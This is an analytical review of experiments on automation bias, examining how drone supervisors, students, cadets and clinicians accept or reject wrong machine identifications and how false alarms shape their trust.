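About 81% of the crowd workers who watched V1 said that they had checked the drone's video or wanted to, almost the same as for V2 (83%). If most of them did check it, the weak form of automation bias, in which people follow the machine without checking the evidence, cannot explain most of the errors. Either they saw the object and believed the drone's report over what they saw, or they could not tell what the object was.

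The comments suggest that many could not tell. Crowd workers left 15 comments about difficulty recognising objects in the video, ten of them from V1 and only one from V2. The paper doesn't give the number of viewers for each video, but 78 workers across five videos averages about 16 per video, and V1's percentages match 14 and 13 people out of 16. If V1 had 16 viewers, as many as ten of them may have struggled to make out the object.

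For those viewers, accepting the drone's label was a reasonable guess. It was not automation bias under the stricter definition, which requires that the person had access to contrary evidence. A baseline group that watched V1 with no report from the drone would have shown how much the footage itself contributed to the mistake.

Two of the seven experts did not accept the drone's false report of a person, which is somewhat better evidence that people could see no one was there. But those two may have guessed correctly or been unsure.

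Crowd workers may also have little reason to look carefully. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared thirteen studies that looked for automation bias, nine of which found it. Five of those nine used crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The four studies that found no bias all gave experts tasks that fitted their jobs. DroneResponse's crowd workers closely resemble those in the five studies. But lack of effort probably doesn't fully explain the result, because most of DroneResponse's experts accepted the false person too. They knew about drones, but they were still watching a recording, and nothing depended on their answers.

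### Did the explanations make it worse?

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations "exacerbated the issue of automation bias", mainly based on the difference between V1 and V2. Viewers' answers about the mission status were 23% correct when the drone was wrong and 62.5% correct when it was right, so viewers seem to have agreed with the drone in both cases.

The experiment could not show this because all five videos contained some explanation. It would have needed to compare people who saw a false report with an explanation and people who saw the same report without one.

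The difference between V1 and V2 is probably too large to be chance, even with about 16 viewers per video. But the videos differ in subject as well as in whether the drone was right. V1 is about a person and V2 is about mist. Mist affects the whole picture, while a person seen from the air is a small shape that viewers have to find and identify.

The questions probably favoured V2 as well. A drone that detects mist flies lower and slower, and the notice on the map gives both the event and the drone's response. A viewer could therefore answer the questions about height and speed by reading the notice. In V1 the response was to track a person, and viewers couldn't tell from that whether the drone had climbed or slowed down, so someone who had correctly identified the object could still have lost marks on those questions.

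A bigger problem is that the scoring gives credit for agreeing with a drone that happens to be right. A viewer who never looked at the video and repeated whatever the drone reported would do well on V2 and badly on V1, whether or not the reports came with explanations. The difference in scores is good evidence that people relied on the drones' reports, but it can't show why.

Even in V2, where believing the drone would have led viewers to the right answer about the mist, they got more than a third of the mission status wrong. Some of the lost marks must therefore come from inattention, poor memory or confusing questions. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang also report that viewers could correctly give about four details on average, whether or not the drone was right. They do not explain how this fits with a score that was nearly 40 points lower when the drone was wrong. The two results may come from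 different sets of answers.

V3 and V4 offer a better comparison, because they contain the same events and differ mainly in how much the screen explains. Of the viewers who saw the short explanation, 64% knew about both events, compared with 48% of those who saw the detailed one. The mission status scores were 39.5% and 32%, respectively. The researchers therefore recommend shorter explanations, but the difference in awareness could easily be due to chance. Even if all 78 crowd workers had been split evenly between these two videos, a 16-point difference would not have been statistically significant.

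If the difference is real, it may be unrelated to whether viewers accepted the false mist. Only 25% of V4's viewers noticed that the other drone had switched from searching to tracking after it found a real person. The others may have missed the switch because the detailed box gave them too much to read. The researchers also interpret the fall in awareness as information overload. Attributing the fall to automation bias would require separate scores for the questions about the mist.

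The explanation box in V4 also combined text and video frames, which could have opposite effects. The text gave the drone's reasons for acting, which might persuade a supervisor, while the frames let the supervisor check those reasons. Some viewers of V4 said they looked at the frames instead of the live video. An experiment that adds or removes the whole box cannot separate the effect of the text from the effect of the frames.

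The conclusion could still be true, since some explanations led people to follow more bad advice in the 2024 experiment on explanation styles. But DroneResponse provides little evidence for the conclusion, because it did not test the same drone report without an explanation.

Viewers in the DroneResponse experiment also could not enlarge the video, send the drone back for a second look or suspend the tracking. A working supervisor who was unsure about the object could do all three, and might then catch more errors. But a supervisor several hours into a real search, whose drones have been right all day, may look less carefully than someone watching a 90-second clip for a study.

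### What researchers have tested since

In 2021, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang said they planned an interactive study with more experts. Agrawal's doctoral dissertation, *Human-Drone Collaborations in Human-on-the-Loop Emergency Response Systems* (2022), covers the studies with crowd workers and experts, as well as other subjects, including how people intervene in drone missions and how rescuers can share information through tags on live video. Nobody appears to have repeated the original experiment.

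The interactive study closest to this question is *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, by Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025). Operators spent 20 minutes supervising six simulated drones that searched a town for 18 to 20 targets. A detector checked the camera images and alerted the operator to possible targets. If its confidence was high, the drone stopped and waited for the operator's decision. If its confidence was moderate, the drone kept scanning around the object, and the alert expired unless the operator responded or the confidence rose. The operator could switch to the drone's camera and fly the drone manually before approving or rejecting the detection.

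The false alerts in this simulation were real mistakes by the detector. Barr and colleagues cite earlier work in which detectors did well on standard test images but mistook tree limbs and rocks for people in real-world conditions. They had similar trouble in their own simulator, so they required an operator to approve each target.

Barr and colleagues mainly studied whether a program that suggested the operator's next action would help. Operators with the program found 20% more targets and searched 26% more of the area. Barr and colleagues do not report how often operators approved a false alert, but they must have calculated it, because they built simulated operators using each person's rate of rejecting detections when no target was in view. Subtracting that rate from 100% gives the acceptance rate for false alerts. The acceptance rate might be somewhat high, because operators in the test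 of the program earned 15 cents for each target they identified, and Barr and colleagues mention no penalty for approving a rock.

Other interactive studies have measured the number of objects found or general situation awareness, neither of which shows whether people reject false reports. In *To Swarm or Not to Swarm*, people controlled 20 simulated drones in a search at sea. They had a lower workload and found more objects when they gave areas to the whole swarm than when they set a route for each drone. *Human-Multi-Drone Interaction in Search and Rescue Systems under High Cognitive Workload*, a Swedish thesis, tested two prototype screens with experienced drone pilots from rescue organisations and found that the pilots' situation awareness varied with the parts of the screen.

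#### Drones that describe what they see

The detector in the 2021 study could only choose from a fixed set of labels. Many newer systems use a vision-language model, which can describe an image or answer questions about it. Such a model can handle objects it was not trained to label, but it can also describe things that are not in the image. *Fine-Grained Generative Hallucination Detection and Correction for Aerial Image Captioning* (2026) calls detecting such errors in descriptions of aerial images an "underexplored problem".

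The group behind DroneResponse now uses language models too. Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms*, describe CAIRN, software that interprets the clues drones find and changes the search accordingly. In one example, the researchers told a model that the missing cyclist was riding a red bicycle, then gave it a picture of a damaged blue one. The model classified the bicycle as irrelevant in one answer because the colour was wrong, but as relevant in another, even though that answer mentioned the difference in colour.

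This mistake is harder to notice than a ball labelled "person", because the bicycle is really there and the video seems to confirm the report. To reject the model's conclusion, the supervisor has to remember the description of the missing cyclist and compare it with the video.

A false clue can also affect the rest of the search. CAIRN gives each search strategy, such as following trails or searching near water, a probability of being the best one. When a clue supports a strategy, the software raises its probability from P to

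new probability = (1 + γ) × P / (1 + γ × P)

where γ is the strength of the clue, and lowers the others in proportion. A clue that the software rates "high" for relevance and confidence has a γ of 0.8. Suppose a drone finds a red bag in a lake and the model takes it for the missing child's hat. With the probabilities that Cleland-Huang and colleagues use to illustrate an uncertain search, searching near water would rise from 22% to about 34%, and searching around the child's last known position would fall from 23% to about 20%.

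When no strategy is clearly ahead, CAIRN lets drones switch between the leading ones without approval, as long as they notify the supervisor. When one is clearly ahead, a drone needs a person's consent to switch away from it. Requiring consent helps only if the supervisor notices the drone's mistake, such as a bag reported as a hat. Cleland-Huang and colleagues tested CAIRN in simulation with seven profiles of missing people and 20 clues, but did not test whether supervisors catch its mistakes.

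Some systems interpret images without human involvement. *SkySearcher* (2026) runs a vision-language model on the drone and uses what the model recognises to decide where to look next. In the outdoor test, a pilot flew the drone to the points the software had chosen, but nobody helped interpret the images or plan the route.

The best recent figures on how many false reports a supervisor might receive come from Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues (2026), in *UAV-SwarmAgent*. In their simulation, an operator describes a mission in one sentence, a large model plans the routes, and a much smaller model, small enough to run on a drone, checks the camera images for the incident. The system found the incident in 244 of 255 missions, or 95.7%. It also sent the operator a median of 37 images per mission, and many of them did not show the incident:

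| Incident | Median share of reported images that showed it |
|---|---|
| Wildfire | 57% |
| House fire | 68% |
| Vehicle collision | 74% |
| Oil spill | 95% |

For house fires and collisions, an image counted as correct only if it contained the centre of the incident, so some of the "false" images may have shown its edge. For wildfires, any overlap with the affected area counted as correct, so the false images showed none of that area. Performance on new maps could be worse, because the researchers chose the small model's questions and confidence thresholds using the maps on which they tested it.

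An operator who received 37 images from a wildfire mission might therefore have to reject about 16 false ones. The simulation had no human operators, and Sautenkov and colleagues say the first question for a future study is whether people would catch these errors. They plan to measure error detection when they compare their system with planning routes by hand.

Two studies of drones with language models involved people, but neither was designed to find out whether they noticed false reports. In *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026), Saha, Jagadeesha and colleagues had seven people monitor a simulated drone for about five minutes with and without an AI assistant. With the assistant, average ratings of mental demand fell from 2.29 to 1.43 on a five-point scale, and people rated their trust in it at 4.64 out of 5. Saha and colleagues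 describe no wrong reports, so the high rating may only show that people trust an assistant they have not seen fail. The same rating after a false report would be alarming. In *Chat with UAV* (2025), 60 people with a background in drones or robots watched clips of completed tasks and chose the control system they preferred.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

Researchers could test whether explanations make supervisors more likely to accept false reports by showing three groups the same footage. The first group would get no reports from the drones, the second would get bare reports, such as "person detected", and the third would get the same reports with explanations. The first group would provide the baseline, and comparing the other two would show the effect of the explanations.

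The drones would need to make both true and false reports so that the researchers could tell whether explanations make people more likely to accept any report or worse at telling true reports from false ones. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers could film each scene twice from the same height, once with a person and once with a similar-sized object in the same spot.

Researchers should also check beforehand that the footage shows clearly whether the reported event happened. A separate group could study the footage without the drone's reports or time pressure, and the researchers could keep only the scenes that nearly everyone judged correctly. If supervisors still accepted a report of a person who wasn't there, poor footage would be an unlikely explanation.

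The supervisors should be able to act, for example by opening the video, sending a drone closer, stopping it from tracking or dispatching a rescue team, and the software should record what they do. The researchers should analyse reports of persons and reports of mist separately, since supervisors may care much less about mist.

The experiment would have to be much larger than the one in 2021. If 50% of supervisors accept a false report that comes without an explanation and 65% accept one that comes with an explanation, researchers would need about 170 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 16 people per group, they would have the same chance only if explanations raised acceptance from 50% to about 93%. These figures assume that each person sees one false report. Showing each person more would reduce the number of people needed, but might make them unusually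 suspicious.

Finding several hundred experienced drone supervisors would be hard, so a study of this size would probably have to start with trained novices. Barr and colleagues could give a first estimate much sooner by publishing how often their operators rejected false alerts.

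## How often do people follow a wrong machine identification?

In three experiments on identifying military targets, people followed a machine's wrong identification from about one time in twelve to more than half the time. These tasks resemble drone supervision more closely than Skitka's cockpit program does. The researchers also measured what people did when the machine was wrong, which the DroneResponse paper reports only for its seven experts. Much of the variation in rates comes from differences in task difficulty and in which answers the researchers counted.

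### A robot that disagreed at random

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues gave 135 students a mock drone-strike task. To make the students take it seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. In each of 12 rounds, the students saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to identify it as enemy or civilian from memory. A robot gave its opinion, and the student answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile.

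The robot told students that it could process such images but might make mistakes. In fact, it had no information about the images. It agreed with the student in half the rounds and disagreed in the rest, whatever the student had answered.

The students' first answers were right 72.1% of the time. When the robot agreed, they kept their answer in 98.8% of cases. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell to 53.8%. After hearing the robot repeat its assessment, they reversed 61.9% of their decisions about the missile. It made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen.

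In a second experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, run online with 423 American adults, participants did worse than in the first. They reversed 67.3% of their answers when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. The experiment used three versions of the robot, which made little difference. People reversed 67.9% of their answers when the robot was a humanoid that talked and gestured, and 65.1% when it was a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box. A drone's message on a supervisor's screen is more like the text box, so the lack of a face and voice probably does little to keep supervisors from following a drone's mistakes.

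Some of these reversals corrected a mistake, so the reversal rates are not rates of commission error. If the students' first answers were as accurate in the rounds with disagreement as they were overall, the published figures imply that students gave up about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. So they had some sense of when they were wrong, though not much.

The figures for the second experiment are not quite consistent. If people had reversed 67.3% of their answers whether or not they were right, accuracy would have fallen to about 45%. The reported accuracy is lower, at 41.3%, which suggests that people gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, but Holbrook and colleagues report the opposite. This may be because first answers were unusually accurate in the rounds where the robot disagreed.

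The symbols were also gone by the time the robot spoke, so the students could only compare its answer with their memory of something they had seen for less than a second. This probably doesn't count as automation bias under the definition used by Jovchevski and colleagues, which requires access to contrary evidence. A drone supervisor who can replay the video can check the drone's identification against it.

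### When is it rational to switch?

Changing an answer because an adviser disagrees can be perfectly sensible. Suppose there are two possible answers, a person is right with probability p, an adviser is right with probability q, and they make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right:

chance that the person is right and the adviser wrong = p × (1 − q)

chance that the adviser is right and the person wrong = q × (1 − p)

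The second chance is larger whenever q is larger than p. If both kinds of error are equally bad, a person should therefore switch only when the adviser is the more accurate of the two. For someone who is right 72% of the time, like Holbrook's students, the chances work out as follows:

| Adviser's accuracy | Chance that the adviser is right when the two disagree |
|---|---|
| 50% | 28% |
| 60% | 37% |
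| 72% | 50% |
| 80% | 61% |
| 90% | 78% |

The p in the rule is the person's chance of being right about the particular case, which may be far from their average. People should therefore keep their answer if they saw the symbol clearly, even if the adviser is usually better, and switch if they are guessing and the adviser is right more than half the time.

The robot was right only 50% of the time, so the students would have done better to ignore it and stay at about 72% accuracy. But they didn't know how accurate it was, and nobody told them during the task whether they or the robot had been right. Whether they trusted it too much depends on whether they had good reason to think it was better than they were.

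People seem to have thought the robot was better at the task than they were. In the second experiment, they rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, although they gave these ratings afterwards and may partly have been justifying what they had done. In the first experiment, students who kept their answer against the robot had been more confident in it (66 out of 100) than those who reversed (49). The confidence scale does not measure probability, so these ratings can't be compared directly with the robot's chance of being right. The accuracy figures imply that the answers students gave up had been right about 66% of the time, and the ones they kept about 81%. Giving up the first group would have been a good policy if the robot had been right more than 66% of the time, which is a plausible accuracy for a machine that supposedly analyses images.

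Holbrook and colleagues point out that people might have worked out that the robot was faulty, since it disagreed with them half the time. In principle this is correct, because if two independent judges disagree on half of all two-way questions, at least one of them must be guessing. But an unsure student could easily conclude that they were the one guessing, and 12 rounds provide little evidence either way. A robot that was right 90% of the time would disagree with a student who was right 72% of the time in about four rounds out of 12, and in exactly six rounds about 10% of the time. A robot that guessed would disagree in exactly six about 23% of the time. Six disagreements in 12 rounds are therefore only about twice as likely with a guessing robot as with a 90% accurate one, and for most of the task students had seen fewer than 12 rounds.

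Reasonable doubt therefore accounts for most of the result. The students' weak point was assuming that a machine with no track record was competent, despite its warning that it could be wrong. The experiment had no human adviser, so it is unknown whether they would have assumed the same of a stranger.

Holbrook's participants deferred too much to a useless adviser, but people can also defer too little to a good one, as they did in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled. The AI was right 77% of the time, and people's own first answers were right about 69% of the time, judging from their figures. People with no better information about a particular case should therefore have switched whenever they disagreed with the AI, which would have raised their accuracy to 77%. They switched in about 29% of disagreements, and their final accuracy was about 73.5%. Perhaps people go mainly by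 how sure they feel of their own answer and pay much less attention to how good the adviser is.

### Why eight people did no better than one

If one supervisor accepts a false report, a colleague might catch it. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, tested a version of this idea with 17 people in virtual reality. Each participant saw the landscape from a drone flying 25 metres above it. As an object came into view, a marker appeared over it, red if the AI had classified it as a target and blue if it had not. Participants had 2.5 seconds to press a button for "target" or "non-target". They knew that the AI was not perfect and that they should make their own judgement. In three of the six blocks, the researchers darkened the scene to raise the workload, and the results below come from those blocks.

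The participants worked alone. Baker and colleagues later grouped the participants' recorded answers into every possible team, including 24,310 teams of eight, and took each team's majority vote on each object.

| | AI cue right | AI cue wrong | All objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average individual | about 92% | 43.5% | 84.5% |
| Majority of eight | 99.0% | 42.6% | 89.4% |

The 92% is an estimate based on the other published figures. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who answered incorrectly after a wrong cue had given the same answer as the AI. Individuals therefore followed a wrong cue 56.5% of the time.

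A majority vote is more accurate than a single voter when each voter is right more than half the time and the voters make different mistakes. Eight independent voters who are each right 70% of the time reach the right majority about 87% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties. But if a false cue pushes the average voter's accuracy below 50%, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. Eight independent voters who are each right 43.5% of the time would reach the right majority only about 36% of the time.

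The simulated teams did only slightly better than 36%, probably because their members were not independent. They all saw the same objects with the same cues. Most of the 17 would have resisted a wrong cue when the object was easy to recognise and followed it when the object was hard to recognise. Almost any team of eight would have voted the same way, so adding voters changes very little.

Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised the team's accuracy on the objects with wrong cues to 54.4%, barely better than a coin toss, because people who followed a wrong cue were often confident. The best member of each team averaged 82.6%. Some participants therefore rejected most of the wrong cues, but a majority vote counted their answers the same as everyone else's.

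A second supervisor who reads the same "person detected" message is therefore a poor safeguard. One who watches the video without seeing the message should do better, but people often misjudge the same cases that a machine gets wrong. In Berger and colleagues' data, in cases where the first person had been right, a second person who judged the case without seeing the AI's advice rejected its wrong answer only 47% of the time.

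Baker and colleagues' 43.5% comes from a small sample. Their figures imply that the cue was wrong for about one object in six, or roughly 25 objects per person in the dark blocks, which gives about 400 answers from 17 people. The 24,310 teams were made up of these same people. Team members also could not talk to each other. Discussion might have let the good observers persuade the others, or it might have made everyone more certain of the AI's answer.

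Some of the errors must be due to darkness and haste, but this experiment also had no condition without a cue, so we can't tell directly how many. If a right cue helped about as much as a wrong one hurt, people would have scored around 70% without a cue, and the wrong cue lowered their accuracy by about 25 percentage points. Under the switching rule, a person who is right 70% of the time should usually follow a cue that is right five times out of six. Someone who always followed the cue would have scored about 83%. The average participant, who had two and a half seconds to look at each object, scored 84.5%, an improvement of only about 1.5 percentage points.

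Brain recordings tentatively suggest that the participants could have done better. Scalp electrodes picked up different responses to targets and non-targets over the visual areas of the brain, even in trials where participants followed the wrong cue. Baker and colleagues conclude that the eyes and visual cortex had registered the object correctly and that the error arose later. They also trained software to predict from each person's brain activity, before the button press, whether the answer would be right. By combining these predictions for eight people, they classified 68.3% of the wrongly cued objects correctly. If this interpretation is correct, the participants had taken in the visual evidence and still followed the AI, which is much closer to automation bias in the strict sense than anything in Holbrook's task. The finding is worth following up but remains tentative, because the study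 had only 17 participants and the analysis was post hoc.

### Cadets and the public

The lowest rates come from an experiment in which people could check the machine's answer. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin asked 236 US Army cadets at West Point to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. The cadets gave a first answer, received an opinion from an AI or a human analyst in all but a ninth of the rounds, and could then change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether each opinion was right. They counted commission errors only in the five easier rounds, in which cadets could see enough of the aircraft to identify it by comparing it with a guide.

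The comparison group had done the same task three years earlier, when Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Respondents changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. Since the advice contradicted them only about half the time, they may have followed it in up to 46% of disagreements. For the West Point comparison, the researchers used the 702 respondents who had been to university and were no older than 25.

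They report that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of rounds and the public in 9.0%. A second analysis of the same data in the same paper gives 8.3% and 18.2%. The errors are the same, but the totals they are divided by are different:

| Wrong AI advice followed, as a share of | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Easier rounds with wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
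| Easier rounds with wrong AI advice and a right first answer (rough estimate) | 10% | 35% |

In the first row, the cadets made 20 errors in 516 rounds and the public made 143 in 1,592. The advice was right in about half of those rounds, so nobody could have followed wrong advice in them. The second analysis excludes those rounds and uses a statistical model to adjust for sex, age, skill and attitudes to AI. Its error rates are roughly double those in the first row.

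Even the second row includes people whose first answer already matched the wrong advice. The paper does not give first-answer accuracy for these rounds, but in the practice rounds it was 77% for cadets and 52% for the public. If each group was as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, cadets gave up about a tenth of their right answers and the public about a third. The 53% for Holbrook's students should be compared with the third row.

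The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and concludes that the cadets were no less prone to algorithm aversion than the public. That figure looks wrong. Only about half of the rounds had correct advice, so people would have had to reject it nearly nine times out of ten. More likely, the count includes everyone who kept their first answer, even those who had agreed with the AI from the start. The two groups may well have differed in how often they actually rejected correct advice, but we can't tell from these totals.

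#### The three-year gap

The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after chatbots had become part of daily life for many people. The researchers defend the comparison by arguing that identifying an aircraft takes no knowledge of technology, so the task was no easier in 2025, and that the average person's understanding of AI had probably not changed much. They add that the main difference between the groups is the cadets' training, which the age of the public data does not affect.

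The first argument applies to people's ability to do the task, but not to their willingness to believe an AI. The second is harder to accept, because the researchers themselves attribute part of the cadets' higher scores for AI knowledge and experience to wider exposure to AI since 2022.

The 2023 survey helps in judging how much that exposure might matter. Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into an index from 0 to 1. The rate of switching after AI advice rose from 20% among people with the least background to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% among those with the most. They compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

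The cadets averaged 0.41 on the index and the matched public 0.25. The West Point paper places the cadets beyond the peak, where people rely on AI less. The raw averages of the 2023 survey support this, with a peak at about 0.22. But in the survey's fitted model the peak is at about 0.42, almost exactly the cadets' average, so they should have switched slightly more than the public. The comparison is loose because the two papers weight the parts of the index differently. Still, the whole drop from the peak to the far end of the curve, from 25% to 16%, is proportionally smaller than the difference between the public's 18.2% and the cadets' 8.3%. Greater exposure to AI, whether at West Point or through three more years of chatbots, probably explains only a small part of that difference.

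The gap could matter in ways the index does not measure. By 2025, many more people had seen an AI make a confident mistake. Finding out whether the gap matters would require a public sample from the same year.

#### Were the cadets just better at the task?

The difference in skill is a more serious problem than the difference in years. The public got 52% right in a two-way choice, barely better than chance. By the switching rule, a person who is guessing loses nothing by following another guess, and gains if the adviser is better than chance. The cadets were more skilled, so they had much more to lose. Some of what the paper counts as automation bias in the public may be people sensibly accepting help when they did not know the answer.

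The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, and the cadets' advantage remains. But each person had only five practice rounds, and someone who guesses has about a 19% chance of getting at least four of five right. Adjusting for such a noisy measure can't remove the whole effect of skill. The groups also differed in nationality, and the cadets earned a few bonus points in their course for taking part. The researchers suggest that military training made the difference, which is possible, but the study's design doesn't separate training from aptitude.

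Both groups treated the AI much as they treated the human analyst. Across all rounds, the reported switching rates among cadets were 6.5% for the AI and 6.1% for the human, and among the public 12.1% and 11.1%. In the full nine-country sample, people switched most often for a human analyst who had "undergone extensive testing and training", but when the adviser was still in training they preferred the AI. So these experiments in good part measure a general readiness to take advice, whether from a human or an AI.

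The cadets responded to the description of the adviser. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when it was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested, while the public switched about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). The researchers take this as evidence that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. Relying on the description makes sense when there is nothing else to go on, but in this experiment the well-tested adviser was wrong just as often as the other one, so the cadets' greater trust in it was misplaced. A supervisor who hears that a detector has passed extensive tests could make the same mistake on a mission the tests didn't cover.

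### Why no single percentage describes the bias

Rates vary just as widely in experiments outside the military. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI was right 75% of the time. Participants failed to override about 61% of its wrong advice and overrode 28% of its right advice. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person, and one group saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted their own. This group changed about 16% of their right answers when the AI was wrong and about 59% of their wrong answers when it was right, so they were fairly good at telling right advice from wrong.

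| Experiment | What the percentage counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | Wrong advice that people let stand | 61% |
| Baker and colleagues | Wrong cues that people followed | 56.5% |
| Holbrook and colleagues, students | Right first answers that people gave up | about 53% |
| *What is Human in Judgment?*, public | Right first answers that people gave up | about 35% |
| Berger and colleagues | Right first answers that people gave up | 20% |
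| *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* | Right first answers that people gave up | 16% |
| *What is Human in Judgment?*, cadets | Right first answers that people gave up | about 10% |

The two highest rates come from measures that can include people who would have been wrong anyway. This explains some of the spread, but rates still range from 10% to 53% among experiments that use the same measure. Campagner and colleagues (2026) list many other ways to measure reliance.

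Two medical experiments show how much the measured effect of wrong AI advice depends on the comparison used. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy in reading X-rays by only 4.8 percentage points overall and 9.6 points among students. This second experiment compared each person's answers before and after the feedback, so people had committed to an answer before the AI could influence them. The mammogram readers had not, and the first ten suggestions they saw were all correct, to build trust.

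How often people follow a wrong recommendation also depends on the task and who is doing it. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations, although on average they gave these lower trust ratings than the right ones. The paper contrasts this with an earlier study in which 223 dermatologists classified skin images and mostly kept to their own judgement.

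A single sentence about an AI's accuracy can change how often people follow its mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified images made up of dark and light cells with the help of an AI that misjudged one type of image. In the first phase, the error rate on those images was 13% among people who had read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, 20% among people who had read the equivalent statement that it was right 80% of the time, and 29% among people who had read neither statement.

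Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with a total of 19,774 participants. They trace automation bias to several interacting factors, including professional expertise, knowledge of AI, how hard the machine's output is to verify and how complex its explanations are. An average across such different conditions would describe none of them well. For drone supervision, a measured rate of following wrong identifications is useful only if we also know how often supervisors are wrong without the machine, how often the machine is wrong, and whether the video was clear enough to show the correct identification.

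Holbrook's students, Baker's participants and the cadets also had to choose one of two answers. A drone supervisor can decline to decide and send the drone back for a closer look, but that option may help less than one would hope. In the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could suspend judgement, but almost none did once they had an AI, although its advice was usually wrong. When nothing was at stake, they answered more questions than people without AI, got fewer of them right and felt more confident. They relied on the AI less and overrode it more often when they earned a reward for accuracy.

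## What do repeated false alarms do to a supervisor?

Holbrook's students judged a robot they had just encountered, whereas someone who supervises the same drones for weeks learns how often their alarms are false. In one set of simulated flights, pilots whose alarms were often false took much longer to look into each one, and when they were busy they missed more than half of the real problems. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. The same supervisor could show both this effect and automation bias, though the two seem to be opposites.

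### Choosing when the drone raises an alarm

Designers choose how confident the detector must be before the drone raises an alarm. A lower threshold helps the drone find more people but also causes more false alarms. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, measured this trade-off with YOLO11n, a small detector suited to a drone's computer, on aerial photographs from mountain search exercises.

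| | Stricter threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| People found | 45.1% | 53.1% |
| False alarms per image | 0.87 | 1.68 |
| Alarms that are right | about 50% | about 38% |

The images contain about two people each, so the looser threshold finds roughly 16 more people per 100 images and adds 81 false alarms, or about five for each extra person. Designers also can't be sure of getting the false-alarm rate they choose. When Venkat and Anjali set thresholds at one location and used them at others, YOLO11n raised 1.7 to 3.4 times as many false alarms as intended.

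Designers generally prefer a low threshold because missing a real event is usually worse than raising a false alarm. But the extra detections help only if the supervisor still acts on them. In this example, the gain disappears if the extra false alarms make the supervisor about 15% less likely to act on a true alarm.

In a real search, almost all images show no one, so a far smaller share of alarms are right than in tests. *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR* (Manzini and Murphy, 2023) describes running a detector on 18,759 drone images from the search for Patricia Wu-Murad, a hiker who went missing in Japan. One version flagged 1,522 images, and a version with more training flagged 1,377. People checked every flagged image and passed four on to the search teams. On standard test photographs, about 79% of the second version's detections had been right. In the field, it often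 labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people and failed to recognise members of the search team.

### Compliance and reliance

In 2001, the human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance is agreeing with the automation when it gives a signal, so a compliant supervisor turns to the video as soon as a drone reports a person. Reliance is agreeing with the automation when it gives no signal, so a reliant supervisor leaves the video alone until a drone reports something. In Meyer's model, false alarms reduce compliance, while misses reduce reliance, because people who know the aid can miss things have to keep checking for themselves.

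*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), a technical report that later became a journal article, describes a University of Illinois experiment that shows how to calculate both rates. In the experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while they watched a gauge that was hard to read. They had to press a button when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. Some students had no aid, some had a perfect one, and the rest had a voice alert that was right in only 60% of trials. These students knew which kind of error their alert tended to make.

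| What the aid did | False-alarm-prone aid: trials | Students agreed | Miss-prone aid: trials | Students agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True alarm | 40 | 93% | 8 | 100% |
| False alarm | 32 | 35% | 0 | – |
| Silent, nothing wrong | 8 | 92% | 40 | 82% |
| Silent during a failure | 0 | – | 32 | 5% |

The two rates are:

compliance = alarms the person agrees with / all alarms

reliance = silences the person agrees with / all silences

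With the false-alarm-prone aid, students agreed with about 48 of the 72 alarms (37 true and 11 false), a compliance of 67%. Their reliance, or agreement with the aid's silences, was 92%. With the miss-prone aid, compliance was 100%, but students agreed with only about 34 of the 72 silences, a reliance of 48%. Meyer's model predicts this pattern.

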